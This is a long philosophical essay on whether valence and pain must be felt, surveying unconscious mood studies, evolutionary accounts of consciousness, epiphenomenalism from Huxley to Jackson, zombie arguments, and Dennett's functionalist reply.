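If people sometimes have valence without feeling it, feeling isn't part of what valence is. This seems to happen in everyday life. Someone who has skipped lunch may snap at a colleague, judge a report harshly and sincerely deny being in a bad mood. Mikhalevich notes that moods and emotions regularly affect people's judgement without their realising it.

But a feeling may be present even when a person's access to it is missing or incomplete. The person who skipped lunch may feel irritable without having thought about it, or may notice the irritability and blame the report. Block similarly said that people could hear a pneumatic drill for some time before they realised it.

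This reply shows that unnoticed moods don't prove that valence can be unfelt, but it leaves open whether those moods are felt. Researchers learn about moods mainly by asking people, who could give the same answers whether they felt a mood without noticing it or didn't feel it at all.

*Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* describes an experiment in which Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger flashed happy, angry or neutral faces so briefly that participants were not supposed to notice them. A visible neutral face immediately followed each one, and participants had to say whether this second face was a man's or a woman's. Very thirsty participants then drank more after the happy faces than after the angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood didn't change. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* takes this as evidence that positive and negative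 reactions can be unconscious even in adults.

The result has several weaknesses as evidence for unfelt valence. As in other priming experiments, it is hard to show that nobody saw the faces. In the later experiments in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, emotional faces and pictures again shifted consumption in the expected direction, with no significant difference between hidden and visible faces, but emotional words tended to have the opposite effect. Even an unseen face could cause a felt reaction, and a mood rating might miss that reaction if it was weak or brief, or if people experienced it as a fact about the drink.

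*How do Faces Influence Behavior* sets out two explanations that differ on whether people felt all of the valence. The hidden face may change what people pay attention to, or how much weight they give to the drink's good points, without changing any emotional part of their experience. In that case, part of the valence was unfelt. Or the drink itself may seem more appealing, in which case people felt the valence but attributed it to the drink. The amount they drank is compatible with both explanations.

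Carruthers gives another argument for unfelt valence. Someone proofreading an article reads the word "island" and suddenly thinks of a holiday in the Caribbean. Carruthers's explanation is that the word activated the memory unconsciously, and the memory's positive valence then drew attention to it and made it conscious. If this is right, the valence affected attention before the person was aware of the memory. But Carruthers infers this effect from an explanation of why minds wander and has not observed it directly. A defender of felt valence could say that the word brought back the memory by association alone.

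### Bacteria, sea slugs and machines

Bacteria swim towards food and away from harmful chemicals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Mikhalevich quotes, takes this as a reason to think evaluations needn't always be felt, since bacteria presumably feel nothing. If moving towards things were enough for valence, and valence were always felt, bacteria would have feelings. Most people would reject one of those assumptions rather than accept that conclusion.

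Bacteria swim towards sugar, but that may not mean they have valence, felt or unfelt. Carruthers connects valence with the ability to learn the value of things, which he thinks even snails have. A fixed tendency to swim towards sugar doesn't require that ability.

Sea slugs are a better test case because they do learn. Rhanor Gillette and Jeffrey Brown described a circuit in a sea slug that labels stimuli as rewarding or aversive, directs the slug to approach or avoid them, and strengthens memories of those that stand out. This is close to what evaluativists mean by valence. Researchers disagree about when such evaluation is felt. Mikhalevich reports that Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect the circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings. Godfrey-Smith thinks evaluation becomes felt when an animal can learn to connect its own actions with their good or bad effects. Mikhalevich thinks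 the slug's circuit seems to meet this standard.

The slug's wiring doesn't show which standard for feeling is right. Feinberg and Mallatt could learn everything about the circuit and still think it too small, while Godfrey-Smith could find in it the kind of learning he associates with feeling.

Some AI systems assign a numerical value to each action they could take and choose the one with the highest value. If these systems feel nothing, then values can guide choices without feeling. Mikhalevich accepts that unconscious values seem common, but she adds that this doesn't show they could motivate a complex animal. She mentions a suggestion by Johannes Mahr and Bob Fischer that feeling might let an animal learn things about value that it couldn't learn from an unfelt representation. If so, a rat would need feeling even though a snail could do without it. Mahr and Fischer offer this as speculation,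 but it is the kind of claim the weak form of the competence argument needs, because it concerns what feeling contributes in real animals.

Even a clear case of unfelt valence in people wouldn't settle whether valence is felt in other animals. Mikhalevich points out that although people perceive some things unconsciously, it doesn't follow that animals perceive everything that way.

### Whether evolutionary history can decide

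In *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour* (2025), the philosopher Walter Veit starts from evolutionary history instead of human experience. He argues that consciousness evolved to help animals respond to the challenges of their life histories. Many new kinds of animal appeared during the Cambrian explosion, between about 540 and 520 million years ago, with more complicated bodies and more ways to behave. They faced harder trade-offs, such as whether to feed, flee or fight off an infection. Veit calls the difficulty of such trade-offs *pathological complexity*. He thinks feelings of pleasure and pain solved the problem by letting animals compare every option on one scale.

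De Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, accept for the sake of argument that consciousness has an evolutionary function. They also accept that Cambrian animals needed a common scale, but think this need explains at most why valence evolved, because an unfelt scale would have solved the same problem. Veit concedes that animals could in principle have managed without feeling, but thinks feeling was more efficient and probably easier to evolve. De Weerd and Dung reply that he gives no evidence for this. He would have to know what feeling does before he could say it was more efficient.

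They think the same problem affects any attempt to base a theory of consciousness on evolutionary history. Fossils can preserve the shape of a brain, and old tools can suggest how their makers thought, but neither is evidence of consciousness unless we already have some idea which brains or abilities go with it. Reasoning about the advantages of feeling also requires an idea of what feeling does. Without one, it is easy to invent a history to suit almost any theory. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, for example, proposes that consciousness helped animals understand their own minds and so predict what others would do. That would have been useful too, but it suggests that awareness of oneself is more basic than pleasure and pain, the opposite of Veit's view.

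It is also hard to find evidence against such a theory in evolutionary history. Veit accepts that animals with rich senses but hardly any ability to evaluate what they sensed would count against his view. De Weerd and Dung point out that such an animal might see very well and feel nothing, in which case it would not be evidence about the function of feeling.

They would rather begin with experiments on people and other living animals. For example, researchers could look for a brain mechanism that handles difficult trade-offs and see whether it is more active when people consciously perceive their options. This would connect trade-offs with consciousness, not just with valence, and would be better evidence than a fossil. But researchers would normally find out what people consciously perceive by asking them, so the experiment still wouldn't separate feeling from access.

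De Weerd and Dung use evolution as supporting evidence. The fossil brains of some Cambrian arthropods (the group that includes crabs and spiders) resemble those of their living relatives. If experiments showed that crabs feel pain, the fossils would suggest that arthropods have had feelings for more than 500 million years. If feeling evolved separately in two groups of animals and had the same function in both, that would be some evidence that it generally has that function.

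### Replies from evolution

*As Above, so Below* (de Weerd, 2025) argues that the evidence from evolution supports a need for evaluation, however consciousness is involved. In *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit (2025) replies that de Weerd attacks a straw man. Biologists who study how eyes or immune systems evolved also use what they know about human ones, and nobody thinks this makes their work less Darwinian. Veit can likewise use experiments on people alongside evidence about ancient animals. He thinks researchers who rely too heavily on human evidence risk mistaking what is special about human consciousness for what is basic to all consciousness.

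Veit is right that human evidence becomes a weaker guide the more distant an animal is from us. A hermit crab can't report anything, and its brain is very different from ours. But the comparison with eyes also helps de Weerd. Biologists knew that eyes are for seeing before they worked out how eyes evolved. They can also measure how much better an animal sees with a lens than without one, but nobody has a comparable measurement for feeling. Veit's reply defends his method but leaves the objection about unfelt valence to a separate article, though that objection bears most directly on whether selection favoured feeling.

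Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg also give evolution a central place, but they start from a list of features that most researchers associate with consciousness, including unified perception, flexible values and a sense of the difference between self and world, so de Weerd and Dung don't count this theory among those they reject. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, took their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who listed the features of the simplest living things and then looked for one ability that would require all of them. They propose that for consciousness this ability is *unlimited associative learning*. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, such as the colour, shape and smell of an unfamiliar fruit. It can also change the value it gives them when conditions change, connect events separated by a gap in time, and build on what it has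 already learned.

Jablonka and Ginsburg claim that the processes behind this kind of learning constitute experience rather than just indicate it. On their theory, valence is one component of a larger system, and experience is the working of the whole system. This would answer Mikhalevich's question in favour of adaptation. If selection favoured the learning, it also favoured the system that makes the learning possible, and feeling is not a separate by-product of that system.

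They also think that consciousness then changed the course of evolution, because animals began to choose mates and prey by what they consciously perceived and wanted, and other species evolved elaborate signals in response. But a caterpillar's warning pattern would protect it from any bird that could learn to avoid the pattern, whether or not the bird felt disgust, so the signals are better evidence of learning than of feeling.

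Mikhalevich's main doubt is about the system the theory describes, which resembles the global workspace. A global workspace explains access well, but she thinks it remains unclear whether the information in it also becomes felt, and whether consciousness integrates that information or only results from its integration. Gánti's method works well for life because hardly anyone who finds something that feeds, grows and reproduces still asks whether it is alive. But people do still ask whether an animal feels anything, even when it learns in all the ways Jablonka and Ginsburg describe.

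## The case that feeling has no effects

Jablonka and Ginsburg, like Veit, think that feeling changes what animals do. Epiphenomenalists think that a burnt person would reach for the cloth in exactly the same way even if the burn didn't hurt. If they are right, even the weak form of the competence argument is false, because the pain of an injury never affects a decision.

### Huxley's frogs

The classic statement of this view is the biologist T. H. Huxley's *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). The 17th-century philosopher René Descartes had argued that animals are machines without consciousness. Huxley agreed that they were machines but thought they were conscious. Other vertebrates have a less developed version of the part of the brain that seemed to produce consciousness in humans, and he doubted that something as complex as consciousness could have appeared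 suddenly in one species.

Huxley's evidence that consciousness does not control behaviour came from bodies that seemed to act without it. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing in his feet, but his legs still draw up if somebody tickles his soles. A frog with a severed cord uses its nearest foot to wipe acetic acid off its side, below the cut, and if someone holds that leg, it eventually uses the other one. A frog that has lost the front of its brain can still swim. If it is sitting on someone's hand and the person slowly turns the hand over, the frog climbs carefully over the edge and settles on the back.

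Huxley's human example was a French sergeant with a head wound. Every few weeks he entered an abnormal state for 15 to 30 hours. He ate, smoked, dressed and went to bed at the usual times, but he showed no sign of pain when his doctor stuck pins in him or gave him strong electric shocks. Once, as he wrote a letter, the doctor kept pulling away the top sheet of paper. The last sheet held only his signature, but he went through the motions of rereading the letter and made corrections where the missing words would have been.

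Huxley compared an animal's consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work but does not affect its machinery. He thought the same was true of people, whom he called "conscious automata". In his view, when someone decides to lift an arm, a state of the brain causes the movement, and the feeling of deciding is only a symbol of that state.

The comparison isn't exact, because a real whistle uses steam that could have helped to drive the wheels. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. A frog without the front of its brain will starve rather than feed itself, and the cause could be either the missing tissue or the missing consciousness. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Even if frogs can swim without feeling anything, feeling might still affect what an intact frog does, just as the water affects what Block's hydraulic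 computer does.

### Whether physical causes are enough

A better argument for epiphenomenalism is that physical processes in the nervous system seem to be enough to cause behavior without feeling. The philosopher and psychologist William James set out this argument in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) before attacking it. He quoted the mathematician William Clifford's example of a man who runs because he feels a chill. Signals travel from the skin to the brain and from the brain to the legs, and Clifford thought that each step had a complete physical cause. He compared adding a feeling to this sequence to joining two halves of a train by the friendship between the stoker and the guard.

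James pointed out that if Clifford was right, someone who knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain every word and correction in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning anything Shakespeare thought.

As a medical student, James started an essay defending this view, but he gave it up because he had no proof. He later pointed out that the argument from frogs can be reversed. Huxley reasoned that because the spinal cord acts intelligently without consciousness, the brain may do so too. Other writers started from the brain, whose intelligence comes with consciousness, and concluded that the spinal cord must be slightly conscious.

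James also answered people who said they couldn't imagine an idea moving a molecule. He replied that since Hume, it had been just as hard to say how anything causes anything else. This is a fair reply to people whose only objection is that they can't picture it, but it doesn't answer Clifford, who thought physical causes were enough to explain behavior. To answer him, someone would have to find a gap in the physical sequence, which neuroscientists have not done, or show that feeling is one of the physical steps, as Farnsworth and Elwood believe.

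### The weight of a warm coat

Huxley was one of Darwin's leading supporters, but the philosopher Karl Popper objected in *Epiphenomenalism* that Huxley's view of consciousness conflicts with Darwin's theory. A Darwinian, Popper argued, should expect mental processes to help an animal survive, for example when pain serves as a warning.

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson used a polar bear's coat to explain how feeling could have evolved without helping animals survive. Selection favoured a thick coat because it keeps the bear warm in the Arctic. A thick coat is also heavy, so the bear is slowed down by a trait that came with the warmth. Jackson thought that felt qualities, such as the hurtfulness of pain, likewise come with brain processes that help animals survive. *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (2015) also explores the possibility that feeling is a by-product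 with no function of its own.

The weight of a bear's coat is a by-product that still has effects, like the redness of blood, so the example doesn't show that feeling could have no effects. We also know why warm coats are heavy, since a bear needs a lot of fur to stay warm and fur has weight. Nobody has a similar explanation of why a brain process that registers damage has to hurt.

A process in the brain might cause both the hurt of pain and the movement of pulling away, though most people think it is obvious that the hurt causes the movement. Jackson compares this to watching a Western, in which a fist moves across the screen and then another man's head jerks back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the film and the projector cause both. The same could be true of pain, but we can open a projector and see how it works, whereas nobody has looked inside the brain and found that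 the hurt has no effect on the movement.

### Zombies that say "ouch"

Imagine an exact physical copy of the person with the burnt hand, except that it feels nothing. This copy is a philosophical zombie. The heat activates the same nerves, the hand pulls back, and the copy says "Ouch! That hurt!" It fetches a cloth, and the next day it is more careful with the pan.

Chalmers does not think such creatures exist, but he argues that if we can imagine one without contradiction, the facts about nerves and behaviour do not by themselves determine whether anything hurts. Dennett thought people who believe they can imagine a zombie are mistaken. Jackson shared Chalmers's intuition but thought it made a weak argument, because some people sincerely deny that such copies are possible.

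Cochrane, in *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*, points out that people usually use colour vision to discuss whether feelings could differ while behaviour stays the same. Pain may be a harder case to imagine. It is fairly easy to imagine someone who sorts tomatoes normally but sees green where other people see red. It is much harder to imagine that someone who screams and curls into a ball is feeling intense joy. This is a good reason to doubt that pain and joy could swap places, but a weaker reason to doubt that a scream could occur with no feeling at all.

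The possibility of zombies implies that feeling has no effects in people only when combined with Clifford's claim that physical causes are enough to produce everything people do. If they are, and a zombie has all the same physical causes as a person, then the person's hurt makes no difference to what the person does.

Fitch and colleagues think biology could refute the zombie idea. They argue that if feeling has any function that nothing else performs, an animal without feeling could not perform it. Suppose people have to feel a burn to learn to avoid the pan. A creature that felt nothing might pull its hand away and cry out, but it would be no more careful the next day. It would not be a zombie, because a zombie has to behave exactly like a person.

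A defender of zombies can ask how researchers would discover this function. They might find that certain connections between neurons get stronger when people feel a burn, and that people don't learn to avoid the pan if a drug blocks this change. But a zombie has the same neurons, so the same connections would get stronger and it would learn to avoid the pan too. The researchers would have discovered the function of a brain process that the zombie also has.

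To rule out zombies, Fitch and colleagues would have to show either that feeling does something the neurons don't do, or that feeling and neural activity are the same thing. The first would be astonishing, because neurons would then sometimes fire without a sufficient physical cause. The second would require more than a list of pain's functions. Fitch and colleagues admit that they could seem to be begging the question, since the zombie argument is meant to show that feeling is conceptually independent of behaviour and the brain. They still think that accepting the zombie argument means giving up too soon.

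They also point out that people with disturbances of consciousness, such as schizophrenia or dementia, often have serious problems with behaviour. They take this as initial evidence that consciousness has functions. But both conditions affect the brain as well as experience, so an epiphenomenalist can attribute the problems to the brain.

### Harnad's challenge

Harnad has asked for decades why anything an animal does should be felt. He asked again in 2025, in response to the Royal Society collection that Fitch and colleagues edited, which includes articles by Moncoucy and colleagues, Newen and Montemayor, and Jablonka and Ginsburg.

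He distinguishes two problems. The first is to find out which animals feel. Nobody can observe another animal's feelings, so researchers have to study what it detects and how it reacts. The second is the hard problem of why animals feel anything at all. In a commentary written with ChatGPT, Harnad argues that the collection makes progress on the first problem but assumes the answer to the second.

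A complete account of how a rat detects a hot floor, lifts its paw and later avoids the floor would still leave the second problem unsolved. The commentary makes this objection to one of the collection's articles, which is about rats that remember what happened, where and when. Such a rat may replay past events in its brain, but this doesn't explain why it would feel the replay.

Harnad accepts that feeling plays a role in learning and decisions, calling this "surely true", and asks for an explanation of that role. His question is therefore not an argument for epiphenomenalism. Even a correct account of what feeling does would fail to meet his standard unless it also showed why an unfelt process couldn't do the same thing. The challenge shows that existing theories are incomplete, but it gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

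### Why burns hurt and food pleases

James thought epiphenomenalism failed to explain the familiar fact that burns, wounds, hunger and suffocation, which are harmful, feel bad, while eating when hungry and resting when tired, which are good for the body, feel good.

If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain why beneficial things tend to feel good and harmful things tend to feel bad. James imagined an animal that enjoyed suffocating. If the pleasure made it put its head under water, it would live for four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effects, the animal would come up for air as quickly as any other, and selection could not remove the pleasure. In that case, James argued, burning could give "thrills of delight" and breathing could be agony.

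James knew there were exceptions, such as drunkenness, which is harmful but which many people enjoy. He thought such cases were either not vital or not universal, so selection had little chance to act on them. He cited the physiologist Fick, who suggested that if all rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it or be able to drink it safely.

James also noticed that people are most intensely conscious when they hesitate, as before a dangerous jump, and least conscious when they act from habit. We would expect this if consciousness helped them choose. An epiphenomenalist can reply that hesitation involves more of the brain activity that produces consciousness, but will find it harder to explain the match between harm and pain.

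William Robinson is an epiphenomenalist, but he calls the argument "formidable". *James's Evolutionary Argument* (Robinson 2014) presents it as a comparison of two hypotheses. We can explain why pleasure and pain match what is good and bad for us if they have effects, but not if they have none. The first hypothesis is therefore better on this point, although other problems may make it worse overall.

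### Whether fixed laws remove the luck

Epiphenomenalists can answer that fixed laws of nature tie each kind of brain state to a particular feeling. Suppose brain state A makes an animal withdraw, state B makes it stay, and under these laws A hurts and B is pleasant. Animals that go into state A when they touch something hot will survive better, because they withdraw. Selection will therefore produce animals that find burns painful, even though the pain has no effect on what they do.

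Critics reply that although it is no longer luck that burns cause the state that hurts, it is luck that the laws make A hurt rather than B. The table compares the actual laws with reversed ones. In the middle column, A makes the animal withdraw under both sets of laws. In the last column, the feeling makes the animal withdraw, so it withdraws in whichever state hurts.

| Laws | If feelings have no effects | If pain makes animals withdraw |
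|---|---|---|
| A hurts, B is pleasant | Selection links burns to A, so burns hurt | Selection links burns to A, so burns hurt |
| A is pleasant, B hurts | Selection links burns to A, so burns are delightful | Selection links burns to B, so burns hurt |

If pain has effects, burns end up hurting under either set of laws, but if it has none, they hurt only under the first. Still, by appealing to fixed laws, the epiphenomenalist replaces thousands of small coincidences with one large one. Without such laws, it would be a separate coincidence that burns hurt, that cuts hurt and that hunger is unpleasant.

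The philosopher Alexander Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, thinks most people who reply to James underestimate what they have to explain. Pain varies with the harm it accompanies, so practically everyone finds a broken leg more painful than a pulled hair. Particular needs also produce particular urges, such as a craving for salt when the blood is short of sodium. Biologists often treat complexity and precision as signs of selection. For example, they believed the pecten, an elaborate structure in birds' eyes, was an adaptation before they had a good explanation of what it did.

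Klein also shows that James had considered by-products. James thought the extreme fear of heights was one, because it varies greatly between people and does more harm than good. The pain of a broken leg varies less and is more useful.

An epiphenomenalist could attribute the precision to the brain's injury signal. Selection would favour a brain that registers a broken leg as worse than a pulled hair, because this affects what the animal does. If a law makes stronger signals hurt more, the pain will be as precise as the signal. Similarly, a polar bear with more fur has a heavier coat, although selection never favoured the weight. This reply works if the laws are orderly and make stronger signals hurt more rather than less, but epiphenomenalists can't explain why the laws are like this.

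Those who think feeling has effects may also face an unexplained coincidence. In *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, Corabi (2014) rejects James's argument, which he had earlier defended, and Robinson agrees with part of the criticism. If burns felt pleasant and pleasure made animals withdraw, animals would survive as well as they do now, so selection can't explain why pain, rather than pleasure, makes them withdraw.

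Robinson thinks *physicalists*, who hold that everything about the mind is physical, have a similar problem. Suppose they discover that unpleasantness is a certain pattern of activity in the brain. Before the discovery, it was conceivable that this pattern would turn out to be pleasantness instead, with the same effects on behaviour. Natural selection explains why burns cause the pattern, but not why the pattern feels bad.

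Mørch's solution, in *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, is that pain makes animals avoid things because of how it feels. On this view, there is no possible world in which pleasure drives animals away. This is plausible, because it is hard to make sense of a pleasure that repels someone just by being pleasant. The view would also restore the advantage that James claimed. But if pain has this power, we still have to answer Clifford's question of how it affects nerves that already seem to have sufficient physical causes.

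### Reporting a feeling that does nothing

Suppose someone tells a doctor, "My hand hurts." If feelings have no effects, a brain state causes those words, not the pain, and the person would say them even without the pain. The same is true of everything anyone has ever said or written about feelings, including the works of Huxley and Jackson. A zombie copy of Jackson, which would feel nothing, would have written the same article defending felt qualities.

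Philosophers call this the *self-stultification objection*, because epiphenomenalism seems to undermine itself. According to *Self-Stultification Objection*, the complaint is that we wouldn't know about our own sensations if they had no physical effects. People know there is a pan on the stove because light from it reaches their eyes. If the pan had no effect on them, their belief that it was there would be a lucky guess, and a belief about a pain that had no effects would seem to be one too.

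Jackson's newspaper example helps with part of the problem. Someone who reads in *The Times* that the football team Spurs won can infer that *The Telegraph* has reported it too, because the match caused both reports, even though neither caused the other. Jackson argues that we can know about other people's feelings in a similar way, by reasoning from what they do to the state of their brain, and from that state to what they feel. The same idea would make people's reports of their own pain reliable, because one brain state causes both the words and the pain.

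But nobody can check that a brain state comes with a feeling the way a newspaper reader can buy both papers and check that they report the same matches. Researchers can measure the brain state, but they can learn about the feeling only from people's judgements that they feel something. The objection is about whether such judgements have anything to do with feelings.

Jackson suggests that felt qualities may affect other mental states but nothing physical, partly because this would help explain how people become aware of those qualities. The hurt might then cause the belief that the hand hurts. But if that belief makes the person tell the doctor, the hurt has a physical effect. To avoid this, Jackson would have to say that the belief has no physical effects either. The hurt would then still have no effect on what the person tells the doctor.

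Epiphenomenalists can also say that the pain itself is a person's evidence of being in pain, so the person can know about it even if it doesn't cause a belief. A person and a zombie would both say "it hurts", but only the person would have this evidence and therefore know. This may explain how we know about our pain, but it doesn't explain why our words about pain fit it so well.

Robinson has argued for three decades that the objection fails, in part because he thinks rival theories, such as functionalism, have just as much trouble explaining how we know our own sensations. *Self-Stultification Objection* argues that the burden of proof falls back on him. Strøm-Hansen (2021) defends Robinson's reply in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*.

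Even if Robinson is right about knowledge, the problem of reports weakens the reasons for believing that feelings are something beyond the brain's activity. People would find those reasons just as convincing, and argue for them just as sincerely, if feelings were nothing more than that activity. Jackson's own reason was a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new, and Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out. He later changed his mind, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he says that the argument fails and that in our world someone could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information.

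## The functionalist reply that nothing is left over to explain

Even on Jackson's later view, someone would have to deduce from the physical facts how a burn feels. Dennett thought people exaggerate how much there is to deduce. He held that a full account of what an injury signal does to a person also explains why the injury hurts, and that people who ask for more are relying on a confused idea of pain.

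### A concept of pain that contradicts itself

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), which he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981), Dennett imagines trying to satisfy a sceptic who thinks no machine could feel pain. He starts with a program. When someone types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto a man's left foot, the program predicts that the man will hop about on his right foot, screaming. The sceptic objects that this covers only behaviour. The programmer adds predictions about nerves, memory and attention, and then about the quality of the pain, such as a throb that builds into hot flashes. The program still only describes pain, and nobody expects it to produce pain any more than they expect a simulated hurricane to get them wet.

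The next attempt is a robot that does these things instead of describing them. It trembles, ducks falling objects and says where it hurts, and a light labelled "dull throb" comes on at the right times. The sceptic says that labelling a light doesn't make it a pain. Dennett agrees, but notes that the sceptic had accepted titanium legs and a typewriter in place of a voice. He asks why the light isn't an acceptable substitute too, if it has every function that the sceptic wanted a pain to have.

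To see what might be missing, Dennett draws a flow chart of human pain, based on the science of the time. Injury signals pass through a "gate" in the spinal cord, which other signals can partly close, and then divide between two paths. An older path makes the injury aversive, and a newer one through the cortex identifies the pain's location and kind. Both lead to boxes for belief, memory and desire, and from there to speech and movement.

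The chart has no box for pain itself. Dennett considers adding one between perception and decision. If the box only passes signals along, it adds nothing to the chart. Dennett then asks how the awfulness of pain could get into a box that is supposed to contain it. He imagines two little men inside, one of whom beats the other with chains whenever a light comes on. The box would then contain pain, but the beaten man would feel it, not the person.

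Dennett's main argument is that people's ordinary beliefs about pain can't all be true. Two of them are:

1. Anyone who believes they are in pain is in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.

Together, these claims imply that anyone who believes they are in pain is undergoing something awful. But some patients on morphine say they have intense pain and don't mind it. They seem to believe they are in pain, yet nothing awful seems to be happening to them.

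Someone could save both claims by denying that the patients believe what they say, arguing that people who fully understood the word "pain" would never use it for something they didn't mind. Dennett replies that people would then have to wonder whether their own apparent beliefs about pain were real. They would lose the certainty that made the first claim attractive.

Dennett recommends giving up the idea that pain has any essential features. He thinks scientists should look for whatever brain states normally produce the normal effects of pain, and "pain" should refer to those states, if they exist. The paper's title is therefore slightly misleading, because he doesn't think machines lack an ingredient that people have. Neither a robot nor a person can satisfy a contradictory idea of pain, yet people obviously feel pain. If scientists develop a good theory of pain, he thinks engineers could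 in principle build a robot that fits it. He adds that until people's intuitions changed to match the theory, "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot".

The morphine cases are good evidence that one of the two beliefs is false, but we could give up only the second and say that pain is a felt state that is usually awful. This is close to how the patients describe it. Dennett accepts that such a correction would be harmless if the beliefs were minor, but he thinks they are too central to the ordinary idea of pain. Even so, a conflict between beliefs about pain doesn't show that pain has no felt quality, just as a disagreement between witnesses about a car's colour doesn't show that there was no car.

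### Two operations with the same result

*Quining Qualia* (1988) is a more direct attack on felt qualities. The verb "to quine" comes from a joke dictionary of philosophy and means to deny the existence or importance of something real. Dennett accepts that conscious experience is real and has properties, but he denies that any of them are *qualia* in the traditional sense. Qualia are supposed to be impossible to put fully into words, intrinsic (independent of how the experience is related to anything else), private (so nobody can compare one person's with another's), and directly known by the person who has them.

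In one of Dennett's fifteen thought experiments, someone wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky looks yellow. Nobody else notices a change, so the person concludes that their colour qualia have switched. Dennett describes two operations that could have caused this.

| | Surgeon reverses early visual signals | Surgeon reverses links to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Colour qualia, on the traditional view | Switched | The same as before |
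| Comparison with remembered colours | Works normally | Reversed |
| What the person says about the grass | "It's turned red!" | "It's turned red!" |

The person would be equally astonished after either operation and could not tell from the experience which one had taken place. They would have to ask the surgeon whether their qualia had changed, which is strange if qualia are what a person knows best and nobody else can check.

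The 1978 paper has a similar example about pain. A man who can't stand much pain is treated for this and goes back to the dentist. He might report that the drilling hurts as much as ever but that he can now stand it easily, or that it hurts less. Dennett thinks these reports differ in meaning, but he doesn't think the man can show which is right by comparing the pain with what he remembers from his last visit. Suppose scientists found that the early stages of pain processing were as active as before, and only the effects on the man's goals and memory had weakened. Dennett thinks this would support the first report, at least indirectly.

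Both examples are strong evidence that people can be wrong about how their experiences compare over time, but weaker evidence that they can be wrong about what they are experiencing now. Someone who can't tell whether last year's drilling hurt more may still know that today's hurts. A defender of qualia can therefore hold that qualia exist while admitting that people often misremember them.

Dennett expects people to fall back on a milder definition, on which qualia are just the features that make experiences alike or different to the person who has them. He asks which features count. Some visual experiences make him think about going to bed, and he can notice this about them, but hardly anyone would call it a quale. He suspects that people who try to exclude such cases will end up relying again on the four properties traditionally given to qualia. This is a fair challenge, but pain seems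 to be an easier case than colour, because most people would say that two very different pains are alike in that they both hurt.

### Consciousness as influence

Without qualia, something else has to distinguish injury signals that people feel from those they don't. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (2001), Dennett proposes that the difference is the signals' influence. He largely accepts global workspace theory. In his view, a content's availability throughout the brain is the experience itself, and he warns against treating the experience as a further effect of that availability.

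Dennett compares consciousness to fame. In his example, Jim has written a brilliant first novel and is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. Jim doesn't become famous, because the usual consequences never follow. If they had, he wouldn't also have needed a special glow to be famous. Dennett admits that brain processes can't literally be famous, because fame requires conscious people who have heard of someone. He thinks "clout" is a better word. A process with clout controls what the person does until a stronger one replaces it, and no ruler inside the brain chooses between them.

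This is why Dennett asks about any conscious state, "And then what happens?" He calls this the *hard question*, in contrast to Chalmers's hard problem. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he says almost anything can happen in humans. A person with a burnt hand can swear, make a joke, blame whoever left the pan on the stove, or decide to buy oven gloves. He thinks invertebrates may be limited to feeding, fighting, fleeing, mating and a few other options.

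Nerve endings convert heat into electrical pulses, and Dennett also argues in the 2018 paper that the brain's circuits can use these pulses as they are. He thinks people misunderstand this when they imagine a second conversion further in, where the brain turns the pulses into a burning sensation as a television turns its signal back into a picture. A television makes a picture because somebody is going to watch it, but there is no viewer inside the brain.

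### How Dennett would answer the question

Dennett would explain why pain hurts by describing what an injury signal does once it gains influence. It takes over the person's attention, interrupts their other thoughts, makes them want it to stop, changes what they are willing to do, and leaves a memory. A free-floating rationale, a reason that no mind needs to represent, would explain why evolution favoured a signal with these effects. On his account, there is no further question of why a state that does all this hurts, just as there is no further question of why a man whom everyone recognises is famous.

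If he is right, the competence argument doesn't need a separate premise to get from a signal with intrinsic salience to a feeling, as long as the signal has enough of the right effects. The plain weight in the thorn bush example wouldn't have enough, because it only changes one choice. But experiments could no longer show whether an unfelt signal could do everything pain does, because any signal that did would be felt by definition.

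Dennett doesn't say how much influence is enough, which makes his account hard to apply to animals. The 1978 paper clearly distinguishes human pain from the pain of animals without a neocortex, the part of the brain where he thinks human pain signals are interpreted. In *Consciousness and the Brain*, a review in the London Review of Books, Godfrey-Smith agrees with Dennett that the concept of qualia was a mess, but he thinks it had the one advantage of allowing for a kind of feeling simpler than consciousness. An injured squid may be able to do very little with the information that it is injured, but we can still ask whether the injury feels bad to it.

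### Why he thinks zombies are incoherent

The 1978 paper describes a man whose brain works exactly as the flow chart shows, and the chart has no extra box for pain. He believes he is in pain when someone hurts him. Torture works on him, and he is grateful for aspirin. Dennett would not want to tell this man that he is lucky not to feel real pain.

A philosophical zombie would be a creature of this kind. Dennett thinks people who say they can imagine a zombie haven't imagined all the effects of pain, which include believing that one is in pain. He told Frankish in an interview that philosophers who think science can never explain how experiences feel are "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

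He also wrote in 1991 that "We're all zombies", adding in a footnote that it would be desperately dishonest to quote this out of context. He meant that if a zombie is a creature that has everything in a person's brain and behaviour but lacks a further ingredient, then people are zombies too, because no such ingredient exists. He wasn't denying that people feel pain.

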